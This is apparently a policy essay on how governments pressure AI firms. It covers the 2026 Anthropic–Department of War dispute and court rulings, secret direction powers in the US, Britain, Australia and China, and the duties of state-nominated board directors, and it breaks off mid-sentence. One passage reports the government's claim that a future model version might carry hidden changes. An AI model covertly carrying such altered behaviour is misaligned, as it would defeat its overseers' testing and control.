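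In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for sale in China. That summer Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales in return for licenses. Trump said he had asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the 2018 export law forbids charging a fee for a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But Nvidia had little reason to sue, since it preferred 85% of the revenue to none, and it was hard to find anyone else with standing. The government later took a 25% share for a more powerful chip through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad. This avoids a direct tax on exports.

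### Two restrictions in a contract

Anthropic refused what the government wanted and then sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year defense agreement worth up to $200 million.

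That fall the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

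Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The government mainly objected that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. No commander would want to do that during a battle. Officials also became suspicious when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic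 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to this use.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. This is a serious argument for choosing another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do so.

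### The threats and the blacklisting

On February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had not raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that national security depended on it.

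Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority for such a boycott.

Agencies began to comply within hours. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched from Claude to a competitor for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, so the main threat to Anthropic, as to Perkins Coie, was that other customers would leave.

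Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, based on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. In it, Michael said the risk had grown as Anthropic took an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On March 9 it filed a case before Lin in California, challenging the designation under an older defense law and the public orders of February 27. The second law, a procurement law from 2018, gives a company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic filed that petition on the same day as the California case.

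Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, but on April 8 the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed one company's limited financial loss against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defense contracts.

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, and the Washington court followed on September 25 with a two-to-one decision for the government.

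| Question | Judge Lin, California | Majority, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | A risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage or subvert a system | A risk that anyone will manipulate a product so as to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Why did the government act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed notice beforehand | A later hearing was enough |
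| Result | Struck down the designation and the public orders | Upheld the designation |

The different laws explain part of this. The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. Lin also had to judge the boycott and the ban across all agencies, which are much harder to defend than one department's decision to remove a product from its own supply chain.

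The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied partly on timing, because the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. But Amodei also refused the contract term in that statement, so timing alone can't show whether the government was punishing his speech or responding to his refusal. Michael's memo is better evidence of retaliation because it cites Anthropic's behavior in the press, and so is the fact that the February orders reached agencies with no military role. This is strong evidence that the February orders were retaliatory, but it is less decisive for the department's refusal to rely on Claude.

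The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, and that any opaque AI model would carry the same risk. The Washington majority thought that the department could not keep using old versions forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new one through training.

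Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the 2018 law to deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label. The majority's reading would let an official threaten to blacklist any supplier that insisted on a restriction he disliked.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because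 the court had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic had defeated the boycott and the government-wide ban, but the Department of War could still exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

### Why some firms held out

Some firms that resisted depended on the government at least as much as those that gave in. Perkins Coie's biggest clients needed federal contracts, and Anthropic believed that billions of dollars were at risk. But both could keep operating while they asked a judge to remove the immediate threat. Paramount could not complete its merger without FCC approval, and Nvidia could not lawfully ship its chips without a license. Even if they had won quickly in court, they might still have needed approval from the same officials.

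The speed of the courts mattered most where customers were frightened. Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's announcement. By then many agencies had cut off Claude, and many defense contractors were looking for a way to drop it. The order suspended the ban and the boycott, which limited the immediate damage. The government later argued that Anthropic had not really suffered because its revenue had kept growing. Lin answered that the revenue grew while her order was protecting the company.

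Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. In April 2026, with the lawsuits under way, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for finding software weaknesses, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. A law firm or an ordinary supplier would be easier to replace. Anthropic might lose this advantage if competitors could offer equally capable models on the government's terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

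These cases only partly support the claim that officials need no board seat. Officials got money from Nvidia, promises about news coverage from Skydance and free work from nine law firms. But the Department of War did not get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, even after using several of its strongest powers.

### What a state director would have added

One state-nominated director, with a single vote, could not have removed the restrictions either. A golden share could not have removed them directly, because a veto only blocks changes and Anthropic wanted to keep its existing terms. The government would have had to withhold consent for something else, such as a new model or a public share offering, until the company gave way.

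A government-appointed director could have made the outside pressure stronger. In February she might have known how much of Anthropic's revenue came from defense contractors, whether investors were nervous and whether her colleagues would support a long lawsuit. If she had passed this on, Hegseth could have aimed his threats better. He might never have announced the legally indefensible boycott that later helped Anthropic in court.

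Lin found retaliation largely because Trump and Hegseth had publicly announced their reasons and Michael had written his down. A director could also have applied the pressure less openly, by telling the board that the two restrictions were bad for business. If the board had then dropped them, the company would have made its own commercial decision and would have had no one to sue.

Government-appointed directors would make the greatest difference if they held half the board seats, as the Sanders bill could allow. They could then defeat a motion to sue the president's administration, the response that saved Perkins Coie and partly protected Anthropic. Barring them from voting on disputes with the government would help, but they might still learn the company's legal strategy.

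An honest director might have prevented some of the conflict by explaining to officials why Anthropic could not disable Claude during an operation. Michael's memo rested partly on the mistaken belief that it could. But the department's own staff already tested and installed the models, so Michael could have asked them. Correcting the mistake also would not have settled who decides how the military may use Claude.

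Lin's final ruling shows how government control inside a company can weaken legal protection. The housing regulator had joined Trump's ban on Claude, and Lin ordered the agency itself to stop enforcing it. But the government argued that she had no power over what the agency does as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Anthropic did not contest this. Her order therefore does not cover those two companies, whose boards the regulator controls.

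## Secret and emergency powers to direct private companies

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, though it faced consequences for doing so. A direction power removes that choice by letting the government legally order a company to do something, and in some cases the company is forbidden to reveal that it has received an order. If officials can already command an AI firm in secret, one government seat on its board might seem to add little power.

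| Power | What must come first | Who decides | May the firm talk about it? | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US priority order | The president thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defense | The president or an agency he authorizes | Usually | The courts |
| US emergency economic order | A declared emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | The president | Usually | The courts |
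| US national security letter | The records are relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation | A senior FBI official | Not if the FBI adds a gag | The courts |
| British technical capability notice | A minister considers it necessary and proportionate | The minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Only with the minister's permission | A senior commissioner and a special tribunal |
| Australian technical capability notice | The demand is reasonable, proportionate and feasible | The attorney general, with another minister's approval | Only for limited purposes, such as legal advice | An expert panel and the courts |
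| Chinese intelligence request | An intelligence agency wants help | The agency | No | No independent court |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. At first it also let the president requisition property and control wages and prices, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let those powers expire in 1953.

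The main surviving power to command companies is the priority order. A federal agency gives its order a rating, and the supplier must fill it before any lower-rated or unrated work, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. An AI firm short of computing power might have to serve the military before its other customers. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

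It is much less clear that a priority order could force a firm to change its product. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. When Hegseth threatened in February to use the act against Anthropic, the company could have argued that it had never sold Claude without its two restrictions. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model and was only rejecting a contract term. Hegseth blacklisted the company instead, so no court had to decide the question.

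The act also lets the president demand information. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used it to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their training plans and security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of safety tests. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the requirement was about to take effect. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

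While it lasted, this order gave officials some of the early information that supporters want from a state-nominated director, without giving them a vote or a say over the chief executive. But the companies wrote the reports themselves, so a chief executive with a secret copy of a model could have left it out. The next president could also revoke the order with one signature.

Presidents have interpreted "national defense" very broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how Biden used Defense Production Act subsidies for clean energy and Trump used them for natural gas. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported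 that the latest money was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Republican support for the pipeline does not show that the money was a political favor. But the sums are growing, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion under the act for 2027, more than twice what Congress had provided since 2020.

A House bill would limit the president's power to issue priority orders to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August no senator had introduced a matching one. The limit may be weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

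Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and those parts lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the next expiry date as September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a stopgap funding measure drafted in August, moved that date to December 11, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the measure became law in early September. If Congress let the act lapse again, the government would lose its power to issue new priority orders but keep its power to block foreign takeovers, which is permanent.

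### Emergency orders and gags in the United States

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The act does not cover purely domestic decisions, but most frontier AI firms have foreign customers and investors. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the act to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large AI models.

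Orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act are normally public, so a company can challenge them openly. In 2020 Trump tried to use the act to ban the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, and federal judges blocked both bans. The TikTok rulings relied on the act's exemptions for personal communications and informational material. An AI firm could try the same argument if a president used the act to control its model's answers.

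Surveillance orders are harder to fight in public. A senior FBI official can use a national security letter to demand customer and billing records, but not the contents of messages, from a communications company without first asking a judge. If the official certifies that disclosure could cause harm, such as endangering an investigation, the company may tell only its lawyers, the people it needs to comply, and anyone else the FBI allows. The FBI can ask the company to name everyone it tells except its lawyers. Since 2015, a company that objects to the secrecy requirement has been able to make the government defend it in court.

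A special court meets in secret to hear applications for foreign intelligence surveillance. In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to hand over foreign users' communications under a temporary surveillance law. Yahoo refused, and the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008, but the public did not learn which company had fought the case until 2013. A company can therefore contest a secret order but have no way to win support from customers or legislators.

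### Britain's secret directions

The clearest example of a secret power in long use is section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984, which let ministers give communications companies directions in the interests of national security or foreign relations. No judge had to approve them. A minister was supposed to show each direction to Parliament, but could keep it secret on security grounds and forbid the company to mention it.

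Ministers used section 94 to collect records of who had contacted whom, and when, across large parts of the population. GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, received them from 2001, and MI5, the domestic security service, from 2005. The government admitted this only in November 2015. A tribunal ruled the following year that the collection had been unlawful until that admission, because the public had no adequate way to know about the rules. In 2018 the tribunal found that foreign secretaries had given GCHQ too much freedom to decide what data the companies had to supply.

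This shows that a democracy with a free press and independent courts can leave a broad power over companies almost unexamined for more than a decade, though it does not prove that ministers used the records against political opponents.

Parliament replaced section 94 with the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which has tighter rules. A minister can issue a technical capability notice requiring a company to be able to help when officials later obtain a warrant. The notice does not itself authorize anyone to read a customer's data. Before issuing it, the minister must consult the company and get approval from a judicial commissioner, normally a retired or serving judge. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head commissioner to decide.

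The company can also ask the minister to review the notice. The minister then needs the head commissioner's approval to confirm or change it. Under a rule introduced in 2024, the company must not make changes that would reduce its existing ability to help while the review continues. The government can therefore in effect freeze part of a technology firm's product before the dispute is over.

### The order to Apple

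In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to keep the ability to access data that users anywhere in the world stored on iCloud, its online storage service. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a judge issues a warrant. Within weeks, Apple withdrew the feature from new users in Britain and told existing ones that they would have to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

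Apple went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases. The government wanted to keep the existence of Apple's claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. That August, the U.S. director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times then reported that officials had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

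Throughout this time the government would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the information regulator, let the Home Office give the same answer to a freedom of information request. The government lost this argument before the tribunal on November 19, 2026. Martin reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) that the tribunal found that confirming the notice would tell adversaries nothing they could not find elsewhere. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and will hear that question in the first half of 2027, about two years after Apple changed its product.

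Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges, describe a hearing in three parts. The first was public. Apple could attend the second, but the civil liberties groups that had also sued could not. Neither Apple nor the groups could attend the third, where a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued points on their behalf. This is more review than section 94 required, but Apple was still excluded from part of its own case.

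The judgment also quotes a letter from two members of the U.S. Congress, which says Britain let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff but prohibited it from discussing the matter further with Congress. The British government may have had diplomatic reasons, since it was negotiating with the administration. But as a result, officials with power over Apple could hear its account, while legislators who might have questioned those officials could not.

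The British government responds that a judge can already authorize a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the same should apply online. It told Martin that decisions about public safety belonged with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a strong argument against letting executives decide alone, but it does not explain why even the existence of the notice had to stay secret.

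### Australia and China

Australia passed a law creating similar powers in 2018. The heads of police and intelligence agencies can order a communications company to give help it can already provide. Only the attorney general, with the communications minister's approval, can order it to build a new capability. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, and the government may not require a "systemic weakness" in its security. Anyone who reveals an order without permission can face up to five years in prison. In the law's early years, agencies relied mostly on voluntary requests.

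Australia's separate law on critical infrastructure covers data storage and processing, so it could apply to the data centers that run AI models. The home affairs minister can direct an operator to remove a security risk, but must first obtain an adverse assessment from the security service and negotiate in good faith. During a serious cyberattack, the government can have its own specialists take action on the operator's systems if the prime minister and the defense minister agree.

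China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less specific. Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn of it, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. People can complain about officials who exceed their authority, but no independent judge has to approve a request. There is little public evidence of how often agencies use the law on technology companies. The official who sits on the board of ByteDance's subsidiary would probably not need to invoke the law, since managers already know they have a duty to cooperate.

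### When a secret order reaches the board

Suppose a British AI firm offers a chatbot whose stored conversations only the users can read. One of the firm's seven directors is a state nominee. A minister sends the firm a technical capability notice requiring it to be able to read the conversations, and forbids it to disclose the notice.

The notice reaches the firm's chief lawyer. The law prohibits the firm and its staff from revealing it to "any other person" without the minister's permission and makes no express exception for the board, so she asks which directors she may tell. The minister could approve all seven, or he could approve only the chief executive and the state-nominated director, who already has a security clearance, and say that the others do not need to know.

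The firm can ask for a review or go to the tribunal, but one director can't normally do either on its behalf. If only two directors know about the notice, the board can't hold an informed vote on whether to challenge it. The chief executive might decide alone, or be too worried about the secrecy rule to act.

The state-nominated director could be useful as a witness. She might see that the notice goes beyond what the minister told the commissioner, or that the minister has linked it to a request about a newspaper's account. She could not tell the newspaper, and she would need permission to tell a member of Parliament. But British law lets people give the commissioners information for their work without breaching the secrecy rule, so she could report her suspicions to the commissioner who approved the notice.

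She could also be the firm's ally. If she has worked in government, she may know which part of the demand officials need and suggest narrowing it to that. She could argue for a legal challenge, and colleagues might listen because she is not protecting her own shares or pay.

But she could just as easily pass information to the minister. She may hear that the lawyers think the case is weak, or that the firm will withdraw the feature rather than spend two years in court. If the minister learns this, he has no reason to compromise. Her duty to keep the company's secrets should stop her from telling him, but a conversation between two people who both know about the notice would be very hard to detect.

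Whether a government-appointed director becomes a safeguard or a route to political control depends largely on who can dismiss her and who decides which directors may know about a secret order. A judge, rather than the minister, could decide which directors may know, and the firm could keep her out of discussions of its legal strategy. Neither rule would stop her from reporting an abuse to the commissioner.

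Secret orders also make it easier for company insiders to hide misconduct. A chief executive who kept an unlogged copy of a model could tell his board that the copy was for a classified government request he was not allowed to discuss. Most directors would have no safe way to check. One of the better arguments for having a director with a clearance and the right to ask the commissioner is that she could find out whether any such order existed.

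### Orders compared with board seats

On any single question, an order is more powerful than a board seat. Apple changed its product in Britain after one notice, while a director with one vote in seven would have had to persuade at least three colleagues. But most orders are narrow. A minister can use a technical capability notice to preserve access to data, and an agency can use a priority order to move ahead of other customers. Neither lets officials choose the chief executive, see next year's budget or suggest that the firm drop a lawsuit, all of which a director can try to influence.

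The legal limits are also firmer for some orders than for a director's advice. A director can give advice without anyone's approval, but for these orders a British minister needs a commissioner's approval, and an American president must at least cite a statute that a judge can read. In the earlier hypothetical bargain, the official's threat failed because carrying it out would have done him too much harm. A gag can reduce that harm by keeping the press away, but requiring an independent judge to approve each order can increase it again.

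Secret orders and government-appointed directors also leave different evidence. Even section 94 produced written directions that a tribunal could examine years later, while a private conversation between a director and a minister may leave no record. An order is easier to trace once someone is allowed to look, but until then the public may not know that it exists, whereas a government director's seat on the board is public knowledge.

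A state-nominated director's inside information could help an official decide what to order the firm to do, so keeping directors separate from the officials who issue orders would do more good than banning only the directors or only the orders. The director could come from a body that issues no orders to the firm, and the law could forbid officials who do issue them from asking her about the firm.

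## Whom a state-nominated director serves

In England, and in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a director owes loyalty to the company, not to whoever chose her. A state-nominated director may therefore break the law if she answers an official's questions about her firm. Some governments have changed the loyalty rule for their own appointees, and the Sanders bill would change it a great deal.

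### The ordinary rule

33 Bedford Row's *Breach of Directors Duties and Unlawful Preferences under section 239* quotes the main duties in Britain's Companies Act 2006. Section 172 requires a director to act in the way she honestly thinks most likely to make the company succeed, for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. Section 173 requires her to exercise independent judgment, and section 175 requires her to avoid conflicts of interest.

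English judges dealt with nominee directors long before the act. In *Scottish Co-operative v Meyer* (1959), a wholesale society had set up a rayon cloth company with two outside partners and named three of its five directors. When the society no longer needed the company, it cut off the company's supplies, and its three nominees did nothing to stop it. The House of Lords made the society buy the partners' shares at a fair price. Lord Denning said the nominees' position became impossible as soon as the society's interests diverged from the company's.

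Under a later case, *Kuwait Asia Bank*, nominee directors must ignore the interests and wishes of whoever appointed them. The law firm Conyers notes that academics have criticized this as too rigid. The Court of Appeal was more flexible in *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009). It held that nomination does not by itself create any duty to the nominator, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009). A separate agreement or office can create one, according to Soteris Pittas & Co LLC (2019), but it can't reduce what the director owes the company. She may consider her nominator's interests only if she genuinely thinks doing so is best for the company.

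A director also isn't excused because she served in name only. CMS's *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders* describes a director who let an investment fund exchange its holdings for securities worth much less, as the group behind his appointment wanted. The Privy Council held that he had failed to exercise independent judgment, even though he was paid very little.

Delaware applies much the same rule. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study, which found that UOP would be a good investment for Signal at up to $24 a share. Signal paid $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a director who serves two companies owes each the full duty.

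Elson and Goossen (2016) argue in *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom* that a director appointed by a government is in a "fiduciary bind". She must by law serve the shareholders, but her sponsor expects political results. If she helps her sponsor in ways that harm the company, the shareholders can sue her. They call the position impossible, but they assume that governments mostly want to save jobs and win votes. A dangerous release could cost an AI firm a lot of money, so a director who cares about safety can often argue that delay is in the firm's interest.

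The rule has another weakness, which Collins Seitz, a Delaware Supreme Court justice, raised on a panel that Elson moderated. Seitz had earlier represented the board of AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008. He said that shareholders in a heavily regulated industry do not benefit when the board picks a fight with its regulator. A director could therefore honestly conclude that the company should do what a minister wants because he can hurt the company if it refuses. The duty of loyalty forbids her to obey the minister for his own sake, but it does not stop her from giving in to a believable threat against the company.

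### Government directors at a railroad and a satellite company

Congress has sometimes given government-appointed directors duties to the government. The Pacific Railway Act of 1864 raised the number of government directors at the Union Pacific Railroad from two to five, alongside fifteen elected by shareholders. Every committee had to include at least one of the government directors. They had to inspect the line, answer the interior secretary's questions and tell him anything his department ought to know. But the company's board set their pay.

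The government had a lot to protect, since it lent the railroad about $27 million in bonds and gave it large areas of land. *The Union Pacific Railway* explains how the shareholders profited from this aid. They formed a construction company, the Crédit Mobilier, and had the railroad hire it, so they were on both sides of the contract. The construction company made between $6 million and $20 million. After a quarrel, both companies handed their powers to seven trustees, all prominent shareholders, who paid for the construction and distributed the proceeds. The government directors had a right to sit on the railroad's committees, but the trustees were not a railroad committee.

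One government director, Congressman James Brooks, was supposed to watch the company's insiders, but they gave him Crédit Mobilier shares that entitled him to part of the profits. He put the shares in his son-in-law's name. The House of Representatives censured him in 1873, after newspapers had exposed the scandal.

Congress took a different approach with Comsat, a company created to run communications satellites. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* established it as a for-profit company, not a government agency, and provided for the president to appoint three of its fifteen directors. Congress did not give these three a separate task or tell them to report to anyone, so they had to work out for themselves how their job differed from that of the other twelve. The White House (1975) announced the nomination of George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO labor federation, and Frederic Donner,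 a former chairman of General Motors. The two might well have disagreed about what the public needed from a satellite company.

The legal scholar Christopher Stone blamed the failure of Union Pacific's public directors on vague duties and their own lack of professional standing. In 1975 he proposed a revised role, in which public directors would check how information moved through a company and listen to employees' concerns. DeMott (1977), in *Reweaving the Corporate Veil*, concluded that the institution itself was the problem, because public directors had also failed at Comsat and at General Aniline and Film. She expected other directors to treat public directors with hostility, and noted that those at Union Pacific had complained of being treated "as spies and antagonists".

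Three companies are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. But the Union Pacific shows that vague duties were only part of the problem. Congress gave the government directors specific instructions to inspect and report, yet the money still went through a body on which they had no seat. A chief executive at an AI firm could do something similar by moving a risky project into a separate company.

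### Replacing the duty, or leaving it alone

The defense contractors' committees described earlier rest on agreements that go further than the railroad act. According to Verstein, these agreements are written to override the outside directors' ordinary duties under state law, so that the directors are to fulfill their duties only "in a manner believed to be in the U.S. national interest". In theory, he writes, they would have to accept an enormous cost to the company for a trivial gain in security. It is uncertain whether the agreements have this effect. In a footnote, Verstein describes the directors as keeping their ordinary duties and also consulting the government.

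The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, takes nearly the opposite approach in its 2024 *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*. It says state-nominated directors should have the same duties as other directors and act in the company's interest. As an owner, the state should set broad goals openly and leave the board to pursue them. Ministers should not sit on boards. If a government wants a company to do something unprofitable for the public's benefit, it should disclose both the request and the cost.

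This would keep a minister from privately telling a director how to vote. The OECD wrote its guidance for companies that states control, so it works less well for a government that holds one golden share and wants a say over a single dangerous release. Such a government could still follow the main idea by publishing its safety goals for the firm and sending any request about a particular model to the whole board.

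### The duties clause in the Sanders bill

Under the U.S. Senate bill S. 4825, the government's directors would have to advance the fund's five goals, which include worker welfare and public safety. Doing so would count as consistent with a director's duties even when it hurt the company or its other shareholders financially. This clause would override state law and the company's charter. Nobody could sue a government director, or challenge an action the board took under the clause, for advancing the goals.

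The clause's purpose is easy to defend. Suppose a director votes to cancel a very profitable model because it could help terrorists, and admits that the company would probably never have had to pay for the harm. At an ordinary company, shareholders could accuse her of sacrificing their money to her own cause. The clause would let her give her real reason instead of pretending that cancelling the model was good for profits.

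She already has some of this protection. Delaware judges rarely second-guess directors who have informed themselves and have no personal stake in a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. On safety and security, OpenAI's agreement with California goes further and requires its directors to consider only the company's mission. The clause would therefore matter more at a company such as Google's owner, Alphabet, whose charter states no public purpose.

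The danger is that the clause would also protect a director who was following political instructions. The bill does not rank the five goals, and they often conflict. A director who wants to delay a release can cite public safety. If an official wants the release to go ahead, the director can instead argue that delay would lead to job losses or leave one competitor too far ahead. The bill does not require her to obey officials, but it also does not require her to disclose their requests.

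A shareholder could still sue over a bribe or a leaked secret, since neither suit would challenge the goals themselves. Proving that a director had voted for political reasons would be much harder if she could always name a goal that her vote served.

Shareholders might have few other ways to hold the government to account. Kahan and Rock explain in *When the Government Is the Controlling Shareholder* that people can sue the federal government only in federal court and only for the kinds of claims Congress has allowed. In the right circumstances, shareholders could still bring a plausible claim in Delaware against the directors of a government-controlled company. The Sanders bill would give the government half the shares and weaken that claim.

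Congress could keep much of the benefit with a narrower clause that protects directors only when they slow or stop something for safety reasons that they put in writing. The clause could also withdraw protection from any director who hid an official's request from the board. A director could then take a costly stand on safety, but would have no special protection for pushing to release a risky model to please an official.

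### What the director may tell the ministry

In English law, a director needs the company's permission to pass its confidential information to the person who nominated her, which the company can give in its articles or in an agreement. Delaware law is less strict. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a judge wrote that when everyone understands a director to be a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. An American government with shares in an AI firm might therefore learn a great deal through its director unless an agreement prevented this.

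The same judge described how a company can limit what such a director sees. It can agree on limits with her in advance or openly form a committee without her. It can also withhold its lawyers' advice once she clearly knows that she and the company are opponents. An AI firm considering a suit against the government could use such a committee, unless the state's directors held half the seats and voted against forming one.

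If a state-nominated director at an AI firm had as broad a duty to report as the Union Pacific directors had, officials could use her reports to pressure the firm as well as to supervise it.

During the Second World War, the US government partly separated the roles of director and inspector at companies it had seized from enemy owners. According to an account Verstein quotes, the directors whom the official in charge appointed had the same duties as any other directors but could consult his office about its policies. At companies vital to the war, he sometimes placed separate representatives to inspect the business and report to him. An AI firm could have a resident inspector who reported on models and logs, and a state-nominated director who did not report at all.

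If the director does report, the law could limit her reports to safety matters. The board could receive a copy of each report, except when she suspected the board itself of wrongdoing. After the AIG rescue, the government put its shares in the company into a trust. Peter Langerman, one of the trustees, told Elson's panel that this separated the roles of owner and regulator. A director who reported to such a trust would at least not be informing the officials who could punish the firm.

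### Secrets inside the board

A security committee creates the opposite problem, because its members may know things that they can't tell the rest of the board. At defense contractors with foreign owners, this secrecy is deliberate. The foreign owner can't get around it by choosing a trusted statesman who already has a security clearance, because its directors must not have one. Verstein counted 317 companies with such directors.

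A director at a $2 billion firm told Verstein that the firm had to spend $30 million to make sure that an unclassified contract did not indirectly undermine its classified ones. If a security committee asked an AI firm's board for the same amount and could not explain why, directors without clearances could trust the committee or refuse and risk losing the government's business. They would probably approve the spending. Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's report, so they would have little to fear from shareholders if the money were wasted.

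The members with clearances are in a harder position. Suppose the board is about to approve a model's release, and they learn from a classified test that the model is much better at attacking power grids than the firm's own tests suggest. They normally owe their colleagues any information that matters to the decision, but describing the test would be a crime. They can vote no and say they can't explain why. This may work once or twice, but a committee that often asked the board to trust it in this way would in effect be running the company.

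It would help if the agency had to supply an unclassified summary, such as "the model's hacking ability is higher than your tests show". The firm could also get clearances for some directors outside the committee, so that they could check the committee's claims. Neither remedy would help if officials had classified something to hide a favor. In that case, the committee's members would need the right to take the material to a cleared person outside the ministry, such as an inspector general.

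### A minister's phone call

Suppose an AI firm's board is split three to three over releasing a new model, and the state-nominated director has the deciding vote. The safety staff want another six weeks because the model's safeguards against hacking often fail. The minister phones her and tells her to back the release now, so that he can announce it at his party's conference. The rules give her different instructions:

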